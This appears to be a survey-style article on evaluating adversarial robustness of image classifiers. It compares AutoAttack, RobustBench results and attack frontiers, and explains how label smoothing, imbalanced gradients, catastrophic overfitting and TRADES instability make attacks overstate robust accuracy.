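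None of these comparisons shows how far any attack's estimate is from the true robust accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack gives no estimate of this gap and no way to use more computation to close it. They run a large pool of attacks that each search for the smallest successful change, including a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its permitted region after a success and expands it after a failure. For every picture they keep the smallest change that any attack found, and they call the resulting curve of robust accuracy against ε the attack frontier. Their index measures how much of the drop along that curve a given attack achieves, so 100% means the attack matches the frontier at every ε.

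Under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on 13 models not used to design the new ensembles. An ensemble limited to 4,000 passes per picture equalled or beat it on nine of the 13, and one limited to 12,000 did so on ten. Under the ℓ2 norm, which measures a change by its Euclidean length, AutoAttack scored as low as 93.7%. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten values of ε per model, so small differences mean little. The frontier is the best result of known attacks, so a stronger attack could lower it.

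## How often has one attack been enough?

The largest early record of AutoAttack's results comes from the paper that introduced it. Croce and Hein ran the attack on more than 50 models from 35 defence papers. Forty-nine of these models were deterministic, meaning they always produce the same output for the same image. Croce and Hein used the original weights where they could get them and otherwise retrained the model with its authors' released code.

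For 48 of the 49 models, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of them. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in their paper. They had used a version of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

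Without the 13 large drops, the median reduction was about 3 points, which is still enough to change a ranking. Rice and colleagues had reported 58% for plain PGD training, above the published 57.4% for a method that starts from a pre-trained network and 56.3% for one that adds unlabelled photographs. Under AutoAttack, the three models scored 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03% respectively, so the order reversed.

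These results show that the original evaluations were too weak. AutoAttack may be too weak as well, because its figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. To find out how much AutoAttack misses, an evaluator has to try other attacks on the images it didn't break or prove that no attack can break them.

### What the ensemble adds to its best member

The four attacks inside AutoAttack already provide a rough check on one another. If three more attacks of different kinds break hardly any pictures that the best one missed, there are probably few breakable pictures left. On CIFAR-10, the best member is usually targeted Auto-PGD, and for ordinary variants of adversarial training the other three add very little to it:

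| Training method | Targeted Auto-PGD | All four attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 44.28% | 44.04% | 0.24 |
| TRADES | 53.10% | 53.08% | 0.02 |
| Plain PGD training (Rice and colleagues) | 53.43% | 53.42% | 0.01 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.22% | 43.21% | 0.01 |
| FreeAT | 41.64% | 41.47% | 0.17 |

Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. For every model whose published robust accuracy had dropped by 10 points or less, the results of targeted Auto-PGD alone and the full ensemble differed by at most 0.30 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test images. For five models with drops of 23 to 40 points, the difference was between 0.65 and 4.26 points. For the five CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes, targeted Auto-PGD and the full ensemble gave the same robust accuracy to two decimal places.

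Even a much shorter attack gives nearly the same results as the full evaluation on such models. The appendix to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, describes a run of targeted Auto-PGD with three target classes and 20 iterations for each, or 60 iterations per image. AutoAttack uses 900 for its targeted Auto-PGD alone. The short attack's results differed from those of the full evaluation by less than half a percentage point on average.

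But the choice of attack matters. Run alone, targeted Auto-PGD would have lowered 45 of the published robust accuracy figures for the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square. On its worst model, targeted Auto-PGD left robust accuracy just under 12 points higher than the best single attack did. The gap on the other attacks' worst models was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. An evaluator who could run only one of the four on an unfamiliar CIFAR-10 model should therefore run targeted Auto-PGD.

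This advice fails on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The usual MNIST budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Square was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth, which had no robustness. On the MNIST network trained with Mądry's method, accuracy was 90.57% under targeted Auto-PGD, 88.56% under Square and 88.50% under the full ensemble. Mądry's team had reported 89.62%, so targeted Auto-PGD alone would have given a weaker evaluation than theirs. On the eight models with some robustness, it overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points relative to the ensemble.

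The training methods were largely the same on both datasets. The MNIST list includes Mądry's method, TRADES and FGSM-RS, and on all three networks a gradient-free attack did better than the gradient-based ones. An evaluator therefore can't pick the right single attack from the name of the training method. AutoAttack as a whole worked on both datasets with one set of parameters, so it has a much better record as the "one attack" than any of its members.

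### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench has applied AutoAttack to far more models than the original study did. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, with a fixed perturbation budget for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10.

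Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), argue that a standard attack is reliable only if the benchmark restricts which models it accepts. They set three conditions:

- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. A defence that rounds every colour value to a few coarse levels breaks this rule, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output exactly as it was.
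- The model must be deterministic. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and the model may classify the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

They write that defences breaking these rules often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. They promise to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for such defences. The rules also reflect a choice to limit effort, since adaptive attacks, according to the RobustBench website, are valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise.

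Entrants must also have a public paper that describes the method and share the trained weights with the maintainers. If they supply only their own AutoAttack result, the leaderboard can list it temporarily as unverified.

Any variant of adversarial training that produces an ordinary network satisfies the three conditions, because such a network has gradients, is deterministic and contains no optimisation loop. Some models with added components also satisfy them, such as the k-Winners-Take-All network. It is deterministic, has no loop and generally has non-zero gradients, even though they mislead gradient-based attacks.

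On that network, Square lowered robust accuracy more than 10 points further than the gradient-based attacks had. Croce and colleagues treated this as a warning sign. A white-box attack can use everything Square uses, plus the gradients, so if Square does better, the gradients are probably misleading. The original paper had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and it fell to 7.40% when they reran Square with 30 random restarts instead of one.

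AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. RobustBench marks such entries as potentially unreliable, and its maintainers try their own adaptive attacks on them and invite others to do the same. When the paper appeared, k-Winners-Take-All was the only marked entry.

RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, but Square's lead on the MNIST models is so large that the warning would very probably appear for networks trained with Mądry's method or TRADES. It would correctly indicate that gradients are unreliable, even though nothing about the training method is unusual. The warning can also fail to appear when AutoAttack misses adversarial examples, because Square may miss them too.

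### What outside attacks have found

RobustBench publishes two figures for each model, the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found. The difference between them measures how much outside attacks have added. A page called *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website contains a copy of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard with 95 entries, the newest from 2024. An outside evaluation had lowered AutoAttack's figure for 14 of them:

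| Type of entry | Entries lowered | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without added components | 11 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers | 1 | 0.37 |
| Network with a neural ODE block | 1 | 7.08 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 1 | 11.10 |

For the 11 ordinary entries, the outside attacks broke between one and 13 more pictures out of 10,000. The appendix to *RobustBench* reports four runs of AutoAttack with different random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points, or about two pictures in 10,000. An outside attack that broke only one or two more pictures may therefore have done no better than another run of AutoAttack would.

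The neural ODE entry adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing adversarially trained network. The combined model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. An outside evaluator then ran Auto-PGD on the original network, without the block, and tested the resulting images on the combined model. This lowered its score to 64.20%, which is 2.36 points below the best known figure for the original network. The block had made the model look almost 5 points more robust than the original network, but there is no sign that it added any robustness. AutoAttack's warning did flag this entry, as it did k-Winners-Take-All.

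The small reductions are less reassuring than they look, however. All 11 ordinary entries come from three papers that tested their own models with another attack, MultiTargeted, as well as AutoAttack. For most other entries, the two figures are equal because nobody has reported a lower one, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether anybody has tried. Thirty-two entries have no recorded warning status, including the models trained with Mądry's method and TRADES.

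Even known results can disappear from a leaderboard. An early copy of the RobustBench site lists the model by Qin and colleagues at its published robust accuracy of 52.81%, with a note that AutoAttack was slightly less effective. The later copy lists 52.84% as the best known figure. The difference is trivial, but it shows that a stronger result may be missing even when the AutoAttack and best known figures are equal.

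Systematic tests are better evidence because they cover models whose authors had no reason to look for a lower accuracy. In the comparison described earlier, the CR attack usually reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, but only by about half a point even on GAIRAT, the ordinary CIFAR-10 variant with the largest gap. The leaderboard copy does not mark GAIRAT as unreliable, so an error of that size can occur without a warning.

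Researchers have been attacking Mądry's CIFAR-10 network the longest. His team ran a public contest to attack it. By the time of the *RobustBench* paper, the best attack on the contest's list led the second-best by 0.03 points, and the second-best led the third by 0.04, so several attacks had apparently reached almost the same limit. Croce and colleagues caution against generalising from this network, because researchers have tested new attacks on it and on the TRADES network so often that some attacks may be overfitted to those two.

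### How close the figures come to proof

All the comparisons so far set one attack against another, and every attack might miss the same adversarial examples. Verification methods instead calculate limits on how far a network's outputs can move when the input changes within the budget. If the true class still has the highest score in the worst case these limits allow, no permitted change can cause an error. The share of test images that pass this check is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

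One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study was trained to be easy to verify, and its designers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test pictures. Targeted Auto-PGD alone gave 94.88%, which is at least 0.92 percentage points too high. Square, another attack in the AutoAttack ensemble, removed most of that overestimate.

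The leaderboard copy includes a similar network for CIFAR-10. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.40 points.

These are the only results here that limit AutoAttack's error without depending on other attacks, but they cover an unusual kind of network. Training for verification encourages a network to behave simply enough for the calculated limits to be tight, which may also make it easier to attack thoroughly. This training can also greatly reduce accuracy: the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 87.14% for the one trained with Mądry's method.

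For ordinary adversarially trained networks, proofs usually give a lower bound far below the true value, especially if training didn't involve verification. RobustBench leaves out lower bounds for this reason. A large gap between proof and attack on such a network could come from a weak proof, a weak attack or both, so it gives little evidence about whether AutoAttack was sufficient.

### The attack frontier across norms

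The most extensive recent comparison of attacks is *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026. Scionis and colleagues ran a pool of attacks on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each combination of model and norm. The pool's combined results form the attack frontier described earlier.

Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they looked for smaller ensembles that come close to the frontier. They chose these using 17 of the models and kept the other 13 for testing. Their procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack improves the result most per additional pass through the network, until it reaches the computation limit. This produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per picture, each extending the one before. On average, the ensembles came almost as close to the frontier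 on the 13 held-out models as on the other 17, with a difference of less than 0.4 points in every norm.

The table shows the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the new ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack. The first two results columns compare full curves of robust accuracy against ε, and the last two compare robust accuracy only at the standard ε. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes.

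| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 passes | Whole curve, 12,000 passes | Standard ε, 12,000 passes | Mean robust accuracy at standard ε, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The last two columns matter most for judging whether AutoAttack is enough, because published claims usually concern one ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was the stronger test on eight of the 13 models. The larger ensemble beat it by at most 0.2 points, or two pictures out of 1,000, even though its 12,000 passes took nearly twice the most computation AutoAttack used on any held-out model. Scionis and colleagues suggest that researchers have worked on ℓ∞ attacks for so long that little improvement remains.

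AutoAttack appears to do worse in the ℓ2 norm, but none of the 13 held-out models was trained against ℓ2 changes. Twelve were trained against ℓ∞ changes and one against changes to a few pixels. The largest error was on an ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞ robustness, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy in the ℓ2 norm and the 12,000-pass ensemble left 15.5%.

Four of the 17 models used to choose the ensembles were trained against ℓ2 changes alone. On three of them, AutoAttack and the 12,000-pass ensemble gave identical ℓ2 robust accuracy at the standard ε, and on the fourth AutoAttack's figure was 0.1 points lower. The comparison should favour the new ensembles, since they were chosen partly on these models. Four models are not many, but together with the ℓ∞ results they suggest that AutoAttack's figure is close to the best available when the test uses the norm the model was trained for. When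 the test uses a different norm, AutoAttack's figure can be several points too high.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about whether one attack is enough. AutoAttack is not in the pool, so the frontier does not always lie below AutoAttack's result and can't serve as a strict standard for it. All the attacks in the pool also use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles cannot faithfully test defences that hide their gradients. This is a concern for ordinary variants too, since Square found adversarial examples on MNIST that the gradient-based attacks missed. A frontier made only of gradient-based attacks could therefore be too high on MNIST, and the error would not be detectable from the frontier alone.

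### Rankings that depend on ε

Scionis and colleagues also reran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the models at each one. Across those budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ norm.

For example, one CIFAR-10 model was trained against ℓ∞ changes and another against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. Under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first model had 71.1% accuracy and the second had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the first model's accuracy fell faster and dropped below the second's.

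Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier to rank models without choosing an ε. For each picture, they take the model that is hardest to fool and record how large a change is needed to fool it. This gives the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust as the best real one on every picture. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier's. In the ℓ2 norm, the model trained against all three kinds of change scores 60.4% and the one trained against ℓ∞ changes scores 59.5%, although the first is 12 points behind at the standard budget.

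AutoAttack's figures for both models can be accurate at every budget and still produce different rankings, so reordering of this kind doesn't mean that the attack failed. Some movement is inevitable because the ranking at a budget of zero depends only on accuracy on unaltered pictures. Even with sound measurements, an evaluator may be able to claim only that one model is more robust at ε = 0.5, not that it is more robust in general.

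One weakness of the area score is that it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, including budgets much larger than any the model was trained for. An evaluator who cares about small changes should prefer the curve itself.

The curves can also save computation. More attack steps can only lower a measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues propose testing a new model with 4,000 passes first. If its curve already lies below the 12,000-pass curve of an established model, they reject it without further tests. A future attack could still lower the established model's curve, however, so the procedure shows only which model does better under these ensembles, not which is truly more robust.

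### Reusing adversarial examples

The evidence so far comes from attacks run separately on each model. The stronger reading of the claim is that one set of adversarial examples would be enough to evaluate every variant. Croce and colleagues studied the networks in RobustBench's collection and report that adversarial examples transfer strongly from one robust network to another. Examples made for robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones.

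This reading requires transferred pictures to give the same robust accuracy as a direct attack, and strong transfer doesn't guarantee that. In the first section's examples, many transferred pictures fooled the second network, which could fairly count as strong transfer, but reusing them still overstated robust accuracy by 14 to 21 points.

Croce and colleagues also describe attacks as transferring strongly from ordinary networks to robust ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Zhang and colleagues' TRADES model, which resisted most adversarial images made for an ordinary network. The two teams may have measured success differently, or their networks may have behaved differently.

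How an attack searches also affects how well its examples transfer. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its examples lie on or very near the decision boundary. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of randomised models because even a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo such a change. Two separately trained variants differ by more than that, so FAB's examples are probably a poor choice for reuse on other variants.

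Transferred pictures are a useful addition to the direct attack. The neural ODE model lost 7 points that AutoAttack had missed when it was tested on pictures made for the network it was built on. Testing each picture takes one forward pass, and because any success counts, adding these pictures can only tighten the bound. They are most promising when an evaluator suspects that a model's gradients are misleading and has a closely related model with ordinary gradients to attack instead.

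## When does an ordinary-looking variant mislead the attack?

A model's gradients can be misleading even if only its training is unusual. Croce and Hein re-evaluated published models and found 13 whose robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported. Five of these were adversarially trained WideResNets, a standard type of image network, with no added component. The table lists these five CIFAR-10 models, followed by one from Atzmon and colleagues and the one trained with Mądry's method.

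| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training, second network | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
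| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Mądry's method | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

According to their papers, the first five models were all more robust than Mądry's network, but under AutoAttack they are all less robust. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would not have revealed this, because its result is only 0.7 points too high for Mądry's network but 28 points too high for feature scattering.

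### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, tried to prevent a different kind of false robustness, called label leaking. Most training attacks use the true label to choose the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation and ignore the picture, which can make it more accurate on perturbed training pictures than on clean ones.

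Their training attack therefore does not use labels. It moves every picture in a batch to a random point within the budget and compares the network's outputs for the altered pictures with those for the clean ones. An optimal-transport calculation matches the two sets so that the total distance between matched outputs is as small as possible, where distance grows with the angle between the output vectors. The attack then takes one step of size ε in the direction that increases this total. The network trains on the resulting pictures with label smoothing of 0.5, so the training target gives the true class only about half of the probability and spreads the rest over the other classes.

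Zhang and Wang's published 60.6% comes from a 100-step PGD attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, the strongest white-box attack in their paper. They also checked for false robustness. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 40 lowered accuracy only from 70.9% to 70.3%. Adversarial examples made for an undefended network, or for a second network trained with feature scattering, lowered accuracy much less than the direct attack did. They took the transfer result as confirmation that training had not found a degenerate solution.

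Other results in the same paper look like warning signs in hindsight. Switching the 100-step attack from cross-entropy to the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered the feature-scattering model's accuracy from 68.6% to 60.6%, whereas it slightly raised the accuracy of Mądry's network, from 44.8% to 45.4%. On CIFAR-100, the same switch lowered the feature-scattering model's accuracy from 46.2% to 30.6%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, so the 20-step attack was far from converging.

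Zhang and Wang also trained a model on random noise instead of their training attack, keeping all the other settings the same. It still classified 18.3% of the test images correctly after 100 steps of PGD, compared with 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network. Random noise almost never resembles a worst-case perturbation, so the other settings, which included label smoothing, probably made the model look much more robust than it was.

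### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation. An attack that maximises the margin loss tries to raise the strongest wrong class's logit and lower the true class's logit at the same time. The loss gradient is the sum of two parts:

$$\nabla_x (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

If the parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional classifier. In the following version, with made-up numbers, an attacker may change a single input value by up to 2 in either direction:

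| Change to the input | −2 | 0 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of the wrong class | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | +1 | −3 | −2 |

Suppose the true class's logit has slope −3 at the starting point and the wrong class's logit has slope −1. The margin (wrong logit minus true logit) then has slope −1 + 3 = 2, so PGD moves right. It ends at +2, where the margin is higher but the classifier is still correct. An attack that only tried to raise the wrong class's logit would move left and succeed. A random start far enough to the left would also work here, but an image has thousands of input values, and the misleading region can be very large.

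Ma and colleagues designed the Margin Decomposition attack for this situation. It targets one of the two logits alone for the first 20 steps, then the full margin for the next 80, and switches to the other logit at each restart. It reduced the feature-scattering model's accuracy to 42.16%, compared with 69.35% for PGD with cross-entropy.

Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing because feature scattering, bilateral training and adversarial interpolation all use it. Smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes the same probability. Their logits then respond less to changes in the picture, so their gradients shrink and the true class's gradient dominates. To test this, they trained networks with and without label smoothing of 0.5:

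| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Mądry's method | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Mądry's method, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raises the measured robustness of Mądry's method by almost 6 points under PGD but makes no real difference under the stronger attack. This is the clearest evidence that training alone can cause gradient masking, because each comparison changes one setting and keeps the network's architecture fixed.

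Label smoothing, however, probably explains only part of why PGD overstates feature scattering's robust accuracy. With Mądry's method, label smoothing made PGD overstate robust accuracy by less than 7 points, whereas PGD overstated feature scattering's by 27. Ma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training limits the problem because its training images lean towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the wrong classes' logits from becoming equal. Feature scattering's training attack doesn't aim at a wrong class, so it may limit the problem less.

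The evidence on bilateral training is less direct. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), also by Wang and Zhang, perturbs the labels as well as the images during training. Ma and colleagues measured a strong gradient imbalance in one of the released networks, and PGD overstated its robust accuracy by 22 points relative to Margin Decomposition. They did not retrain the network without the softened labels, so label smoothing is a likely but unproven cause. In the first table, the bilateral network with the higher published figure is the less robust of the two under AutoAttack.

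A model trained without label smoothing can still have imbalanced gradients. Sensible adversarial training, for example, stops perturbing each training picture once the loss reaches a threshold, and PGD overstated its robust accuracy by about 21 points. Ma and colleagues conjecture that the threshold pushes the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, as label smoothing does.

### Very large logits

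The network by Atzmon and colleagues has a different problem, the vanishing cross-entropy gradient described earlier. It classifies 81.30% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy caused errors on only a further 1.63% of the test set.

Rescaling the logits fixes PGD on this network, but it wouldn't correct the imbalance in a margin loss, because it shrinks both parts of the gradient equally and their sum keeps the same direction. An evaluator therefore needs to know why the gradients are misleading in order to fix the attack.

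Atzmon and colleagues published a robustness of 43.17% on CIFAR-10, only 3 points above AutoAttack's result, so they were not misled. But an outside evaluator who relied on cross-entropy would have measured almost twice that figure.

Their MNIST network was harder to evaluate. They had reported 97.35% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced it to 90.85%. Targeted Auto-PGD reduced it only to 94.16%, even though its DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so the size of the logits can't have been the only obstacle. Square alone reduced it to 90.86%, which accounts for almost all of the ensemble's effect.

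### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, the model misleads the attack used to train it, rather than an evaluator's attack on the finished model as in the cases above. FGSM takes a single full-size step, which works if the loss keeps rising along the whole step. Early in training it usually does, so FGSM finds real adversarial examples, and training on them also gives the network some robustness to PGD.

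Training, however, only requires a low loss at the end of the step. The network can achieve this without becoming robust, by bending its loss surface so that the loss rises and then falls again before the step ends. Here are made-up loss values for one picture at five points along an FGSM step with ε = 8:

| Distance along the step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss early in training | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
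| Loss after catastrophic overfitting | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With ten classes, a cross-entropy above about 2.3 means the true class has a probability below 10%, so the network must be wrong. Early in training, the full step reaches a loss of 2.5 and produces an adversarial example. Later, the gradient at the clean picture still points the same way, but the full step overshoots the peak and lands where the loss is 0.1. PGD with a step size of 2 reaches the peak in two steps and produces an adversarial example.

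From then on, nothing in training maintains the network's robustness. FGSM produces pictures that the network already classifies correctly, and the weight updates make it better at classifying them. The training loss falls and accuracy on FGSM pictures rises, so by those two measures training appears to be going well, but accuracy under multi-step attacks can fall to nearly zero within a short stretch of training.

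Label leaking is closely related. In both cases the network does well on the training attack's pictures by exploiting how the attack makes them, and it may do better on these altered pictures than on clean ones. The GradAlign remedy described earlier acts directly on the bent loss surface.

Someone training a model can detect catastrophic overfitting by running a short PGD attack on held-out images after each epoch, and can then keep the weights from before the collapse. An evaluator of the finished model can detect it with PGD or AutoAttack, so severe catastrophic overfitting doesn't by itself require a special attack, but it does rule out FGSM as an attack for the whole family.

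### TRADES from one seed to the next

Feature scattering and bilateral training are unusual methods, but TRADES is one of the most widely used variants. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 TRADES network by only 3.35 points. Even so, Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES (*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, 2024).

They trained TRADES on CIFAR-100 with ten random seeds, using what they call default settings: a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 3. Here β is the weight on the robustness term, written 1/λ in the first section. Seven of the ten models showed gradient masking. One scored 28.72% under ten-step PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack, so PGD overstated its robust accuracy by more than 18 points. Square was the strongest single attack on that model, which suggests that changing the loss would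 not have been enough to fix the gradient-based attacks.

These defaults are the study's own choice, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of published TRADES models are masked. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since seven out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. With β = 6, training was mostly stable. Li and colleagues found masking more likely with smaller batches, larger learning rates, lower β and more classes.

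Their repair is to monitor a measure called FOSC, explained below, during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images when it exceeds a threshold. They got the idea from seeing that some masked runs recovered without intervention. They also suggest choosing more stable settings, or retraining the model with another seed if masking appears.

In this experiment, PGD gave a roughly correct result for some models but not others, even though they all had the same architecture, data, loss and settings. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a paper's method section whether a TRADES model has reliable gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature survey combined with a testing framework, lists the study as contradicting a common assumption that TRADES is safe from this problem.

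### What the diagnostic tests detect

Comparing two losses is the simplest test for most of the cases above. Croce and Hein's results include 18 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of about 8/255 whose published robust accuracy fell by 10 points or less. For 16 of them, accuracy was 0.5 to 3.9 points higher under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy than under targeted Auto-PGD with DLR. The gap was 21 to 40 points for the five outliers and 39 for the network by Atzmon and colleagues. The remaining model, trained with MMA, had a gap of 8 points, and Ma and colleagues separately list it among those with imbalanced gradients.

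A small gap between the accuracies under the two attacks doesn't prove that the gradients are reliable, because both losses may fail on the same images. On Mądry's MNIST network, the two attacks gave exactly the same accuracy, but Square Attack fooled the network on more images.

Several older tests come from a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who listed five signs of obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that are missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker:

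- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.

Ma and colleagues ran these checks on four of the models with imbalanced gradients and found no clear sign of trouble in any of them. The table gives the accuracy under each attack. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and the transferred examples come from ordinarily trained networks.

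| Attack | Feature scattering | Bilateral training | Adversarial interpolation | Sensible training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.40% | 71.10% | 76.94% | 72.71% |
| PGD | 68.64% | 60.95% | 72.48% | 59.86% |
| SPSA | 71.80% | 64.00% | 75.20% | 62.10% |
| Transferred examples | 88.89% | 90.77% | 89.11% | 90.10% |
| PGD with unlimited budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Margin Decomposition | 42.16% | 39.39% | 45.07% | 39.91% |

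PGD was more effective than FGSM, SPSA and the transferred examples on all four models, and with no limit on the perturbation it succeeded on every picture. Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 pictures on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples. An evaluator who followed the 2018 checklist would have accepted results that were 20 to 27 points too high.

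The result of the black-box test depends heavily on which black-box attack is used. On the feature-scattering model, SPSA was weaker than PGD, but Square reduced accuracy to 59.12%, 5 points lower than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which should have raised suspicion. In the first table, Square also beats Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the second bilateral network, adversarial interpolation and the network by Atzmon and colleagues. But it does worse on the first bilateral network and sensible training, so it would have missed two of the six problem models.

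The large-budget test suits models whose gradients have vanished. Once ε reaches half the range of colour values, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so the model has to give them all the same answer. On CIFAR-10, true robust accuracy at that budget can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is much higher, the attack has failed. PGD would probably fail this test on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, because an attack with a zero gradient doesn't move, however large the budget. With imbalanced gradients, a large budget lets the attack succeed even in a poor direction, so the test doesn't reveal the problem.

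Running more iterations shows whether the attack has had time to finish. This check gave a useful warning for feature scattering on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 the accuracy barely changed between 10 and 40 steps and was still more than 30 points too high. More restarts didn't fix this either. When Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each against the feature-scattering model on 1,000 images, accuracy was still 64.10%. A stable result means only that more computation is unlikely to make this attack much stronger.

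The first-order stationarity condition, or FOSC, measures more directly whether an attack has converged. If x is the clean picture, x′ the point where the attack stopped and g the loss gradient at x′, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\; g\rangle$$

The formula gives the further rise in loss that the gradient predicts for the best permitted move from x′. Suppose ε is 8 and the attack has raised one colour value by the full 8. If the gradient for that value is positive, the value is already at the best end of its range and adds nothing to FOSC. If the gradient is −0.1, the value adds 1.6, the predicted rise in loss from moving it 16 units to the other end.

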